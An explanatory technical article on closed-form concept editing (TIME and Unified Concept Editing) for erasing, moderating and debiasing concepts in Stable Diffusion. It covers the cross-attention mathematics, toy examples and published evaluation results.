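# Concept editing as unlearning: redirecting an unwanted concept to a safe one in image models

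## What does it mean to make an image model forget a concept?

A text-to-image model turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned images from the internet, and a finished model can reproduce much of what those images show: objects and famous faces, but also pornography and the styles of living painters. Concept editing changes a finished model so that it stops producing one particular thing. One form that takes little computation redirects the unwanted concept to another one. After the edit, the model processes "a painting by Van Gogh" as if the prompt had named art in general, and produces a painting in no particular artist's style. Researchers often describe such a model as having forgotten, or unlearned, Van Gogh.

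### Who wants a concept gone

The best-known complaint comes from artists. In January 2023, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, one of the companies behind the image model Stable Diffusion, in federal court in California. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) cites the suit as one of the problems that prompted the work, and mentions a catalogue of more than 1,800 artistic styles that diffusion models can imitate. Its methods section uses McKernan's name as the example of a style to erase.

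Private individuals worry instead that a model will replicate private images from its training data, or that people will use it to make deepfakes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists both risks. Someone with these worries might want the company to remove her photographs from the training data, or she might only want the model to stop drawing her face. These requests call for different methods.

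Providers have to keep nude and violent pictures from reaching users, and the obvious tool is a filter. Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker that replaces any image it detects as unsafe with a black one. But the code and the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model computes) are public, so anyone who runs the model at home can switch the checker off. Gandikota and colleagues point to an online tutorial for removing the filter "in 5 seconds". Cleaning the data before training is more thorough in principle, but it requires paying for another training run, and the outcome is hard to predict. Gandikota and colleagues cite one case where removing toxic material introduced new biases and another where offensive content survived the cleaning. These drawbacks make it appealing to change the weights of an existing model instead.

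### From a prompt to a picture

Most of this research runs on Stable Diffusion. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022), people at CompVis (a university research group), Stability AI and the non-profit LAION built the model and trained it on 512-by-512-pixel images from part of LAION-5B, a freely accessible dataset. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design, which has three parts: a text encoder, a network that removes noise, and a decoder that produces the image. The prompt "a bear watching a bird" passes through them as follows.

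The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The developers' model card, CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, describes the encoder as fixed and pretrained. McCormick (2022) presents the encoder's output, called the text embedding, as a table with one row per word and 768 numbers in each row. The bear prompt has a row for "bear" and a row for "bird". Each row is a position in a 768-dimensional space, and the rest of the model has been trained to draw a certain kind of thing when it receives that position.

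The picture itself starts as random noise. To train the model, the developers took ordinary images, used an autoencoder to compress each one into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent), added noise to the grid, and trained a network to predict the noise they had added. Kim and Qi write the quantity that training minimises as

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert n - \Phi_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

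where $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the text embedding, $n$ is the true noise and $\Phi_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The reason for compressing first is cost. Rombach and colleagues put the training of the strongest pixel-level diffusion models at hundreds of GPU days.

Generation runs the process in the other direction. The network receives a latent of pure noise together with the embedding of "a bear watching a bird" and predicts the noise in it. The program subtracts part of that prediction and feeds the slightly cleaner latent back in, usually for several dozen rounds. At each step the network in fact makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

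$$\tilde{\Phi}(z_t, c) = \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\left(\Phi(z_t, c) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)\right), \qquad \alpha > 1$$

This is called classifier-free guidance. The term in brackets is the prompt's contribution, and a larger $\alpha$ pushes the latent harder towards bears and birds. After the last step, the decoder expands the latent into a full-size picture.

That leaves the question of how a row of numbers can make one corner of the picture furry. The noise-removing network contains cross-attention layers for this purpose. In each of them, every position in the half-finished picture supplies a vector called a query, while every token of the prompt supplies two vectors, a key and a value. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues,

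$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(y), \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's current representation of the image, $\tau(y)$ is the text embedding, $d$ is the length of a key, and the three $W$ matrices, called projections, are weights. The layer multiplies a position's query with each key to get a score for each token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the position's output is the average of the values weighted by those shares. If the scores for "bear", "watching" and "bird" at some position are 3, 0 and 0, and we ignore the little words, the shares are about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so the output there is mostly the value for "bear". The keys therefore determine where in the picture a word has an effect, and the values determine what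 that effect is.

In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) plotted these shares as maps for an image of a bear and a bird, and the pixels of the bear lined up with the word "bear". The layout was already visible in the maps from the early steps. When they changed a word in the prompt but forced the network to keep the old maps, the new object appeared within the old composition. Keeping the old maps at every step could constrain the image too much, so that a prompt for a car produced a bicycle. Their experiments used Google's Imagen, which also mixes text into some of its other attention layers, so the details may not carry over to Stable Diffusion, although the basic mechanism is the same.

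In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the image through the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. Editing these matrices so that "Van Gogh" produces the keys and values of "art" doesn't require changing the text encoder, the decoder or most of the network.

### How unlearning came to cover concepts

Machine unlearning started with personal data. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right, with exceptions, to demand that a company delete their data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers and policymakers have proposed unlearning as a way to honour that right since around 2016. Researchers often read the article as covering models trained on the data as well as the data itself, though this is debated. If that reading is correct, a company has no easy way to comply with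 even a single request. Scrapping the model would be extreme, because it also depends on the data of thousands of other people, but nobody can find and delete just the weights that hold one person's record.

A company can delete the record from the training set and train a new model on the rest, so the record cannot have influenced the new model's weights. Researchers call this retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning. It is very expensive for large models, and much of the field's work has gone into cheaper procedures that either give the same guarantee or produce a model provably similar to a retrained one.

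Concepts fit this scheme badly, because no list of records makes up a concept. Bogen and colleagues take Spider-Man as their example. A developer could delete every copyrighted image of him that she managed to find, and the training set might still contain people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes. She could go on to delete comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, at which point she would have lost far more than she meant to. Generative models also raised a new concern. A classifier picks its answer from a fixed set of labels, whereas an image model can produce almost anything, and people began to care about what came out of a model as well as what had gone into it. The word "unlearning" stretched to cover two aims:

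- *Removal* means ending the influence of particular training data on a model's weights.
- *Suppression* means stopping certain content from appearing in a model's outputs, whatever its weights still hold.

Researchers disagree about whether redirecting a concept deserves the name of unlearning at all.

Papers also use the word "target" inconsistently. In *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), the "target concept" is the one to erase. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) uses the term the same way and calls the replacement an "anchor". Kim and Qi write $c_{\text{target}}$ for the replacement ("Artist", when the concept to erase is "Van Gogh"), but elsewhere in the same survey they use "target concept" for the one to erase. Gandikota and colleagues call the replacement a "destination". Here, the *unwanted concept* is the object, style, person or kind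 of content that the model should stop producing, and the *safe target* is the harmless concept that replaces it. *Remapping* means changing the model so that it processes the unwanted concept as if it were the safe target.

### How researchers score an edited model

A good edit removes the unwanted concept and leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers measure removal and preservation separately, because a model that produced only blank grey images would score perfectly on removal. The unintended loss of other concepts is called *collateral damage*.

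The usual measure for objects is classifier accuracy. The experimenter generates pictures from a prompt that names the object and counts how often an image-recognition network recognises it. Gandikota and colleagues did this with Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes from the larger ImageNet collection, generating 500 images per class and classifying them with ResNet-50, a standard network. An edit should lower accuracy on the unwanted class and preserve it on the other nine. Before any edit, the classifier recognised 99.6% of Stable Diffusion's French horns but only 15.6% of its cassette players, so a score of zero after an edit is much weaker evidence of success for cassette players than for French horns. Kim and Qi list this measure as "Erasure Success Rate", although a lower value is better.

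The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP converts both into lists of numbers, and the score is the similarity between them. After an edit, the score should stay high on ordinary prompts and drop when the text is an erased artist's name. The ordinary prompts usually come from COCO-30k, a set of 30,000 captions for photographs of everyday scenes. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, unedited Stable Diffusion scores 31.32 on these captions and the real photographs score 30.41, so a high score doesn't prove that a picture is realistic. The measure is also somewhat circular, because Stable Diffusion's own text encoder comes from CLIP. The protocols in *Erasing with Precision* (2025) avoid that particular encoder for this reason.

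FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two whole collections of images. An image-recognition network reduces every image to a list of features, and the distance depends on the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features in each collection:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better. The images are usually compared with real photographs, which measures their quality, and unedited Stable Diffusion scores 14.49 on this comparison. Gandikota and colleagues also compare the edited models' images with the unedited model's, which measures how much the editing changed the output.

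LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two images look. The experimenter generates one image with the original model and one with the edited model, using the same prompt and the same random seed, which fixes the starting noise. Despite the word "similarity", a higher value means a bigger difference, so LPIPS should be close to zero on prompts unrelated to the unwanted concept. It can detect changes that the CLIP score misses, such as a different dog in a different pose that still matches the caption.

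All three general measures can miss collateral damage when researchers run them on everyday captions, because the damage is most likely in concepts closely related to the erased one, and a broad sample contains few of those. *Beyond Text Prompts* gives the example of erasing guns, which also degrades images of cameras, and adds a separate measure for related concepts. Kim and Qi make a similar point about how erasing Van Gogh can affect the styles of other Impressionists.

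Tests of unsafe content mostly use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote. *Semantic Surgery* (2025), for instance, reports the number of images that NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector, flags across the whole set. This is a harder test than asking for nudity directly, because a prompt can lead to a nude image without mentioning nudity.

Most published tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was released in 2022. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tests all 13 of its methods on this model, and *M-ErasureBench* (December 2025) also uses it for its experiments. Using the same model makes methods easier to compare across papers. But a good score is evidence only about a small model with a single CLIP text encoder, so newer image generators need separate tests.

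## How does one edit send a concept to another?

To redirect "Van Gogh" to "art", an editor replaces the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The new matrices should give the row for "Van Gogh" the key and value that "art" used to have, and keep the keys and values of all other rows nearly the same. Finding these matrices takes no training, because a formula computes them from the old ones and the embeddings of a few phrases. Researchers therefore call this a *closed-form edit*.

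The formula for editing Stable Diffusion comes from work with a more modest aim than erasing concepts and is easiest to understand in that setting.

### Turning red roses blue

When a prompt leaves a detail open, an image model fills it in. A prompt for roses, for example, gives red ones. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduces TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), a method for changing such defaults without retraining. The editor writes a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". After the edit, the model should respond to the source as it used to respond to the destination.

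The text encoder turns both prompts into rows of numbers, and TIME pairs the rows word by word, so "roses" in the source goes with "roses" in the destination. The word "blue" has no partner, so TIME discards its row. The destination's row for "roses" still carries the colour, because the encoder mixes information between words. The edit uses the difference between that row and the source's row for "roses".

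Write $c_i$ for a row of the source prompt and $c_i^*$ for its partner. The output that the edit aims for is whatever the old matrix made of the partner:

$$v_i^* = W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*$$

The method needs no pictures because the model already contains both the original concept and its destination, and the editor only has to name them. For the same reason, the edit can't send a concept to something the model can't draw. Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between how well the unedited model drew a destination and how well the edit towards it worked.

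The new matrix $W$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W c_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert W - W_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

The sum measures how far the source words still are from their intended outputs. The other term adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix and multiplies the total by $\lambda$, a positive number that the editor chooses. Without this penalty the problem would have infinitely many solutions, because a short prompt supplies only a few vectors in a 768-dimensional space. A matrix could map those vectors exactly to their intended outputs while doing anything to the rest of the space. The penalty makes the solution unique and keeps the new matrix close to the old one.

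The minimum has an exact formula:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i v_i^* c_i^T + \lambda W_{\text{old}}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^T + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $c_i c_i^T$ is the 768-by-768 matrix of products of each pair of numbers in $c_i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, each with a key matrix and a value matrix, so the editor applies the formula 32 times. The layers don't depend on one another, and the bracketed matrix that the editor inverts is the same for all of them because it contains only text embeddings and $\lambda$. The 32 edited matrices hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. Orgad and colleagues edited them in about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

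It makes sense to edit the network at this point because the keys and values depend only on the prompt. For a given prompt, they are the same at every denoising step and in every image, so a single change to the matrices holds throughout.

To test the method, the team wrote pairs of prompts such as "a dog" and "a green dog". Each pair had five related prompts that the edit should also affect, such as "a puppy", and five neighbouring prompts that it should leave alone, such as "a cat". They kept the 104 pairs whose destination prompts the unedited model could draw reliably, and used CLIP to judge the images. After editing, 88.1% of the images for the source prompts showed the new attribute, up from 10.5%. The figure rose from 12.3% to 69.0% for the related prompts. But the edit also affected the neighbouring prompts, where the share of images that CLIP matched to the plain prompt fell from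 90.1% to 68.3%. FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions hardly changed, so a general quality check would not have detected this damage.

### The formula on two numbers

A toy version shows where that damage comes from. Suppose an embedding has two numbers instead of 768, and let the old matrix be the identity, so that before the edit every embedding passes through unchanged. The unwanted concept is $c = (1, 0)$, the safe target is $c^* = (0, 1)$, and $\lambda = 0.1$. Since the old matrix changes nothing, $v^* = c^* = (0, 1)$. The formula gives

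$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.091 & 0 \\ 0.909 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix sends the unwanted concept to $(0.091, 0.909)$, close to the safe target, which stays at $(0, 1)$. Sending it exactly to the target would reduce the error to zero but give a penalty of 0.2. The edited matrix has an error of about 0.017 and a penalty of about 0.165, for a lower total of 0.182.

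A third concept, $n = (0.6, 0.8)$, was not a target of the edit. It might be another painter of the same period, whose embedding overlaps with both Van Gogh's and that of art in general. The old matrix left $n$ unchanged, but the edited one sends it to $(0.055, 1.345)$. It has lost almost all of its overlap with the unwanted concept, and its second component has grown from 0.8 to 1.345.

The general rule becomes visible when the formula is rearranged for a single unwanted embedding. For any input $x$,

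$$W x = W_{\text{old}}\,x + \frac{c^T x}{\lambda + \lVert c\rVert^2}\,\big(v^* - W_{\text{old}}\,c\big)$$

The bracket on the right is the step from the unwanted concept's old output to the safe target's output. The fraction in front determines how far each input's output moves in that direction. Its numerator, $c^T x$, measures the overlap between $x$ and the unwanted concept. In the example, the fraction is 0.909 for $c$, 0.545 for $n$, and zero for $c^*$ because it has no overlap with $c$.

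The overlap is also useful. An editor gives the formula a phrase or two, but users will write prompts she never thought of, and the other words in each prompt slightly shift the embedding of "Van Gogh". The edit still applies to these variants because they overlap heavily with the phrase she supplied. In the tests on dogs, the overlap turns puppies green, and presumably some of the cats too.

Raising $\lambda$ makes everything move less. Orgad and colleagues tried a range of values on a validation set of eight entries. At $\lambda = 0.1$, 67.8% of images for related prompts changed as intended and 65.4% of images for neighbouring prompts stayed as they were. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$, the figures were 33.1% and 74.5%. With so few entries, the exact percentages mean little, but the direction is what the formula predicts. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on its size relative to the squared length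 of the embeddings, which is 1 in the toy example but need not be in a real model, so 100,000 is less extreme than it looks.

The same experiments tested two other choices. Adding variants such as "a photo of" and "a picture of" to each prompt, which gives the formula several versions of the same word, raised success on related prompts from 60.2% to 67.8% but lowered the score on the neighbours by a little over two points. Editing only the value matrices lowered success on related prompts to 59.8% and left 69.4% of the neighbours' images intact. Such an edit changes what a word contributes to the picture but not which regions it affects. On balance, the team preferred to edit both the key and value matrices.

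### A list of things to keep

A single penalty on all changes works less well as edits accumulate. When Orgad and colleagues summed 82 edits into one formula, with $\lambda$ raised to 1,000, the edits succeeded on the source prompts (89%), but only 47% of images for neighbouring prompts stayed correct. They had the same problem when they used TIME to balance the sexes in pictures of professions. Editing "software developer" to produce more women also produced more female CEOs. That side effect may be welcome, but it is unintended and makes it hard to adjust several professions together.

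Gandikota and colleagues, a team that included two of TIME's three authors, addressed this with Unified Concept Editing, or UCE. Their editor writes two lists. One is the set $E$ of concepts to edit, each with an intended output $v_i^*$. The other is the preservation set $P$, which holds concepts whose outputs should stay where they are. The objective becomes

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert_2^2$$

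Solving it takes a few lines of calculus. The expression is a sum of squares, so it is lowest where its derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} 2\,(W c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^T + \sum_{c_j \in P} 2\,(W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j)\,c_j^T = 0$$

To keep the next lines short, write $S_E$ for the sum of the tables $c_i c_i^T$ over the concepts to edit, $S_P$ for the sum of the tables $c_j c_j^T$ over the preservation set, and $M$ for the sum of the products $v_i^* c_i^T$. Divide by two and collect the terms that contain $W$ on the left:

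$$W\,(S_E + S_P) = M + W_{\text{old}}\,S_P$$

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket on the left gives the new weights:

$$W = (M + W_{\text{old}}\,S_P)\,(S_E + S_P)^{-1}$$

The last step works only if the bracket has an inverse. Each concept on either list contributes at most one direction to the bracket, and the embedding space has 768 dimensions, so an editor who lists fifty concepts leaves hundreds of directions empty, and the bracket has no inverse. Gandikota and colleagues solve this by adding 768 artificial entries to the preservation set, one for each coordinate of the embedding. The entry for the fifth coordinate, for example, is a vector with a 1 in fifth place and zeros everywhere else. These vectors fill the empty directions and don't correspond to any word.

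If each artificial entry has weight $\lambda$, their tables $c_j c_j^T$ add up to exactly $\lambda I$. An editor who preserves only these entries and no real concepts therefore gets TIME's formula back. This gives another way of looking at TIME's penalty: it amounts to a preservation set that covers all directions equally and gives no extra protection to the ones that matter. UCE lets the editor add extra protection where she expects damage. (With a preservation set broad enough to stand for most of what the model knows, and with the change in $W$ as the unknown, the formula turns into that of MEMIT, an earlier method for editing language models.)

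Later descriptions write the artificial entries as a separate penalty. *Empty SPACE* (2026) presents UCE as a sum of three terms, one each for editing, preserving and keeping the matrix invertible. The documentation for Vision Unlearning, a software library that includes an adapted version of UCE, lists a separate weight for each term (*vision_unlearning.unlearner.uce_sd_erase*), so a user can favour erasing over preserving or the reverse.

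UCE also had to pair words differently. TIME pairs words that appear in both prompts, which works for "roses" and "blue roses" but not for "Van Gogh" and "art", which have no word in common. *ReFACT* (2023) reports trying TIME on edits such as "apple" to "avocado", finding no natural way to phrase the pair, and editing only the padding tokens that fill every prompt out to a standard length. UCE instead pairs the last token of the unwanted concept with the last token of the safe target. In CLIP's encoder, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so among a name's tokens, only the last has a row that can reflect the whole name.

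The procedure stays fast with these additions. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that UCE took 7.2 seconds on one graphics card, while a well-known method that trains the weights step by step took 11.2 minutes.

### When the demands conflict

Go back to the two-dimensional example and put the damaged neighbour $n = (0.6, 0.8)$ into the preservation set, keeping the penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. The formula now gives

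$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.129 & 0.565 \\ 0.871 & 0.435 \end{pmatrix}$$

The neighbour lands at $(0.529, 0.871)$, close to where it started. The unwanted concept still moves most of the way to the safe target, to $(0.129, 0.871)$. But the safe target, which had not moved before, is now at $(0.565, 0.435)$. If $c$ is Van Gogh and $c^*$ is art in general, a prompt for art now produces more Van Gogh than art.

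This happens because $n$ is a mixture of the other two, $n = 0.6\,c + 0.8\,c^*$. Multiplying a mixture by a matrix gives the same mixture of the multiplied parts, so $W n = 0.6\,W c + 0.8\,W c^*$ for any $W$. If $c$ goes to $(0, 1)$ and $n$ has to stay at $(0.6, 0.8)$, then $c^*$ must go to $(0.75, 0.25)$ to replace what $c$ used to contribute to $n$. The penalty on changes weakens this effect, so $c^*$ moves only as far as $(0.565, 0.435)$.

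An editor who notices this might also add the safe target to the preservation set. The table shows where each concept ends up in each case.

| Concept | Before the edit | Nothing preserved | $n$ preserved | $n$ and $c^*$ preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, $c$ | (1, 0) | (0.091, 0.909) | (0.129, 0.871) | (0.247, 0.753) |
| Safe target, $c^*$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.565, 0.435) | (0.208, 0.792) |
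| Neighbour, $n$ | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.055, 1.345) | (0.529, 0.871) | (0.314, 1.086) |

With both preserved, none of the three concepts ends up exactly where it should. The unwanted concept keeps a quarter of its old first coordinate, the safe target gains some of the unwanted concept, and the neighbour loses almost half of what it shared with the unwanted concept. The formula minimizes the total error, which in this case spreads it across all three concepts.

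Zhang and colleagues make the general point in the heading "Closed-Form Solution ≠ Good Solution", and compare the edit to fitting a line through scattered points, where the best line may not pass through any of them. They also prove a bound for edits with one unwanted concept, $c$. Let $N$ be the bracket that the formula inverts. If a preserved concept $p$ satisfies $c^T N^{-1} p \ge \kappa\, c^T N^{-1} c$ for some positive $\kappa$, then the edit moves the output for $p$ at least $\kappa$ times as far as the output for $c$. In the example with only $n$ preserved, the ratio $c^T N^{-1} p / c^T N^{-1} c$ is 0.08 for $p = n$, and the output for $n$ moves 8% as far as the output for $c$. For the safe target, the ratio is −0.65. The theorem doesn't cover negative values, but the same algebra shows that the safe target's output moves 65% as far in the opposite direction, towards the concept the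 edit was meant to remove.

Their remedy is to allow only changes $\Delta W$ to the matrix that have no effect on the preserved embeddings, so $\Delta W\,c_j = 0$ for every preserved $c_j$, and then bring the unwanted concept as close to its target as this allows. In the toy example with $n$ preserved, this rule keeps $n$ exactly in place and sends $c$ exactly to the safe target, but it also pushes $c^*$ the full distance to $(0.75, 0.25)$. If $c^*$ is preserved as well, the two preserved vectors span the plane, so the only allowed change is $\Delta W = 0$. The strict rule still leaves a conflict, but moves it from the preserved concepts to the others, which may well be a good trade.

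*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes UCE as adding a change to the old matrix, and argues that additive changes have built-in geometric limits on how precisely they erase a concept and how well they preserve the rest.

Two dimensions are a harsher setting than a real model, because any third concept has to be a mixture of the first two. In 768 dimensions, three embeddings will normally point in independent directions, and then some matrix satisfies all three demands exactly. Conflicts can still arise when concepts are closely related, because their embeddings can be *nearly* mixtures of one another. Pulling nearly identical embeddings apart requires large changes to the matrix, which then affect other inputs. Long lists of concepts can also use up the available dimensions. In one experiment, Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and preserved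 the rest. When they erased ten, they had 990 names to preserve in 768 dimensions. If those 990 embeddings span all 768 dimensions, preserving them exactly would rule out any edit, as it does in the plane. UCE can still act on such a list because it trades preservation off against erasure.

### Erasing, moderating and debiasing

Nothing in the derivation depends on where the intended outputs $v_i^*$ come from. Gandikota and colleagues use this freedom to treat as one operation three tasks that earlier work had handled separately. The edited concept $c$ and the formula stay the same, and only the intended output differs:

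| Purpose | Example | Intended output $v^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | "Kelly McKernan" becomes "art" | $W_{\text{old}}\,c^*$ |
| Moderating | "nudity" becomes the empty prompt | $W_{\text{old}}\,c_\varnothing$ |
| Debiasing | "doctor" appears with more varied attributes | $W_{\text{old}}\,(c + \alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_p a_p)$ |

Moderating is mathematically the same as erasing, with the embedding $c_\varnothing$ of the empty prompt as the safe target. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes a prompt from the empty one, so making "nudity" resemble the empty prompt also leaves little to exaggerate. The two uses overlap in practice. Gandikota and colleagues say on their project page that they steer artists' names towards either "art" or the empty prompt.

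Debiasing, by contrast, must preserve the concept it edits, such as "doctor". The intended output therefore keeps the original embedding $c$ and adds the embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_p$ of attributes such as "male" and "female", or of several racial categories, with strengths $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_p$. No formula gives the right strengths, so the algorithm searches for them. It generates test images of doctors, uses CLIP to estimate the current proportions, adjusts each $\alpha$ according to how far its attribute is from the desired share, applies the closed-form edit, and repeats. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the goal, the algorithm moves it from the list of edits to the preservation set, so that later changes to "sheriff" don't undo the result for "doctor".

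That means debiasing takes the most computation of the group, since every round requires new images, but it improves on TIME. In TIME, Orgad and colleagues balanced men and women by adjusting $\lambda$ separately for each profession, so that the redirection from "a CEO" to "a female CEO" stopped about halfway. Their search gave values of 60,000 for CEOs, a million for clerks and 0.01 for housekeepers. The adjustment didn't always work on new prompts. The share of women among the teachers, for example, went from 84.8% to 35.2%. Adjusting $\lambda$ also only shifts the balance between two outcomes, so it can't balance an attribute with five values.

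All these edits can go into one calculation, because the formula adds up their terms in the same way. Gandikota and colleagues illustrate their paper with a model in which they erased 100 artistic styles, debiased 35 professions and moderated unsafe content together.

### The same embedding, read differently

The edit changes the matrix that converts the text encoder's output into keys and values. The text encoder itself is untouched, so it still turns "Van Gogh" into exactly the same numbers as before. In the toy example, the unwanted concept still arrives at the cross-attention layer as $(1, 0)$, but the edited matrix converts it into different keys and values, which changes how the rest of the model uses it.

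For comparison, Orgad and colleagues also tried changing the embedding itself. They left the matrices alone and trained the text encoder until its output for the source prompt produced the intended keys and values. This took ten minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for TIME. Even the best setting had a lower combined score than TIME for related and neighbouring prompts (52.1% against 66.6%), and the pictures were often incoherent.

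Leaving the encoder unchanged limits what the edit can preserve, because the encoder gives a word a different embedding in each prompt and an entry in the preservation set protects only one of them. If the entry is "Monet", the formula protects the embedding of the bare name. In "a bridge in the fog by Monet", the name has a slightly different embedding, with its own small overlap with Van Gogh. Zhang and colleagues used a strict rule that in theory preserves the listed concepts perfectly, but their edited Stable Diffusion still lost some accuracy on them. They attribute the loss to the encoder, which adds information about a word's position to its embedding and lets the words of a prompt influence one another.

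The edit also leaves the layers after the keys and values unchanged. They still hold whatever the model learned about painting like Van Gogh, and would respond as before if they received the old keys and values. The edit stops his name from producing those values, but doesn't make them impossible to produce. In the first toy example, the edited matrix has an inverse, so some other embedding still leads to the old output.

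## How well does it work, and for how many concepts at once?

When a prompt names the unwanted concept, the edit usually keeps it out of the image. Gandikota and colleagues made ten edited copies of Stable Diffusion, each with one Imagenette class erased. On average, a classifier recognised the erased class in 78.2% of images before the edit and 2.6% after. Average recognition of the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%, even though the researchers hadn't listed any concepts to preserve.

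Some classes did worse than the average. Garbage trucks still appeared in 14.8% of images and churches in 8.4%, while five classes fell to zero. The team compared UCE with ESD, an earlier method that trains the weights step by step, using a version of ESD that leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged. With ESD, the unwanted objects still appeared in 12.6% of images, and accuracy on the other classes fell to 63.2%. ESD often removed the crosses and tinted windows from a church but left the building in the image.

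This is an easy test of collateral damage, because a tench (a fish) has little in common with a gas pump. The team also erased all ten classes in a single calculation, which reduced accuracy to 4.0% and barely changed the CLIP score on everyday captions, from 31.32 to 31.02. But with all ten classes erased, the test had no other objects on which to measure damage.

Nudity was harder to erase. On the I2P prompts, using UCE to erase "nudity" reduced the number of images the detector flagged by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD. This is probably because prompts that only hint at nudity overlap little with the word the formula redirects. A provider that wants to block nude images would still need another safeguard for the remaining half. However, UCE changed ordinary images less than ESD did (an LPIPS of 0.12 against 0.23).

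### A thousand artists

In an experiment with 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues measured how many concepts one edit can handle, preserving every name they didn't erase. The scores come from images generated for everyday captions.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | | 31.32 | 14.49 | |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
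| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

Quality holds up to about 100 erased artists but has collapsed by 500. The team saw the styles of other artists change after about 300 erasures. With 100 artists erased, the model still produces pictures that fit their captions, but the LPIPS column shows that they differ noticeably from the ones the original model would have produced.

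The series changes the numbers of erased and preserved artists together, because every artist added to one list leaves the other. In a separate test, the team erased ten artists and varied how many they preserved. With 500 or more preserved, the edit hardly affected 100 artists who were on neither list. The model that collapsed also had 500 preserved artists, so a shortage of preserved names is unlikely to be the main cause. A better explanation is the number of dimensions the erased names take up. Five hundred names can fill as many as 500 of the embedding's 768 dimensions, and the edit pushes the output for all of them towards the safe target. An everyday caption will overlap with many of those dimensions, even if it has nothing to do with art.

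### Other teams run the same formula

Results from other teams look much worse. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) erased five Imagenette classes together and tested whether the model could still draw the other five, repeating this for four different choices of classes. UCE fully erased the unwanted classes, which never appeared among a classifier's top five guesses. But for the classes that should have survived, the correct class was among the top five in only 49.5% of images, down from 97.6%.

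The team then erased 25 classes and tested 75 others, 50 of them unrelated to any erased class. The top-5 score for those 75 fell from 96.8% to 0.1%. A classifier guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would get 0.5%, so the model had stopped producing recognisable objects.

Two newer papers also re-ran UCE. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on up to 50 objects and on 50 artists. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to erase 64 concepts of different kinds together. The table compares the results, with the unedited model's score in brackets where available.

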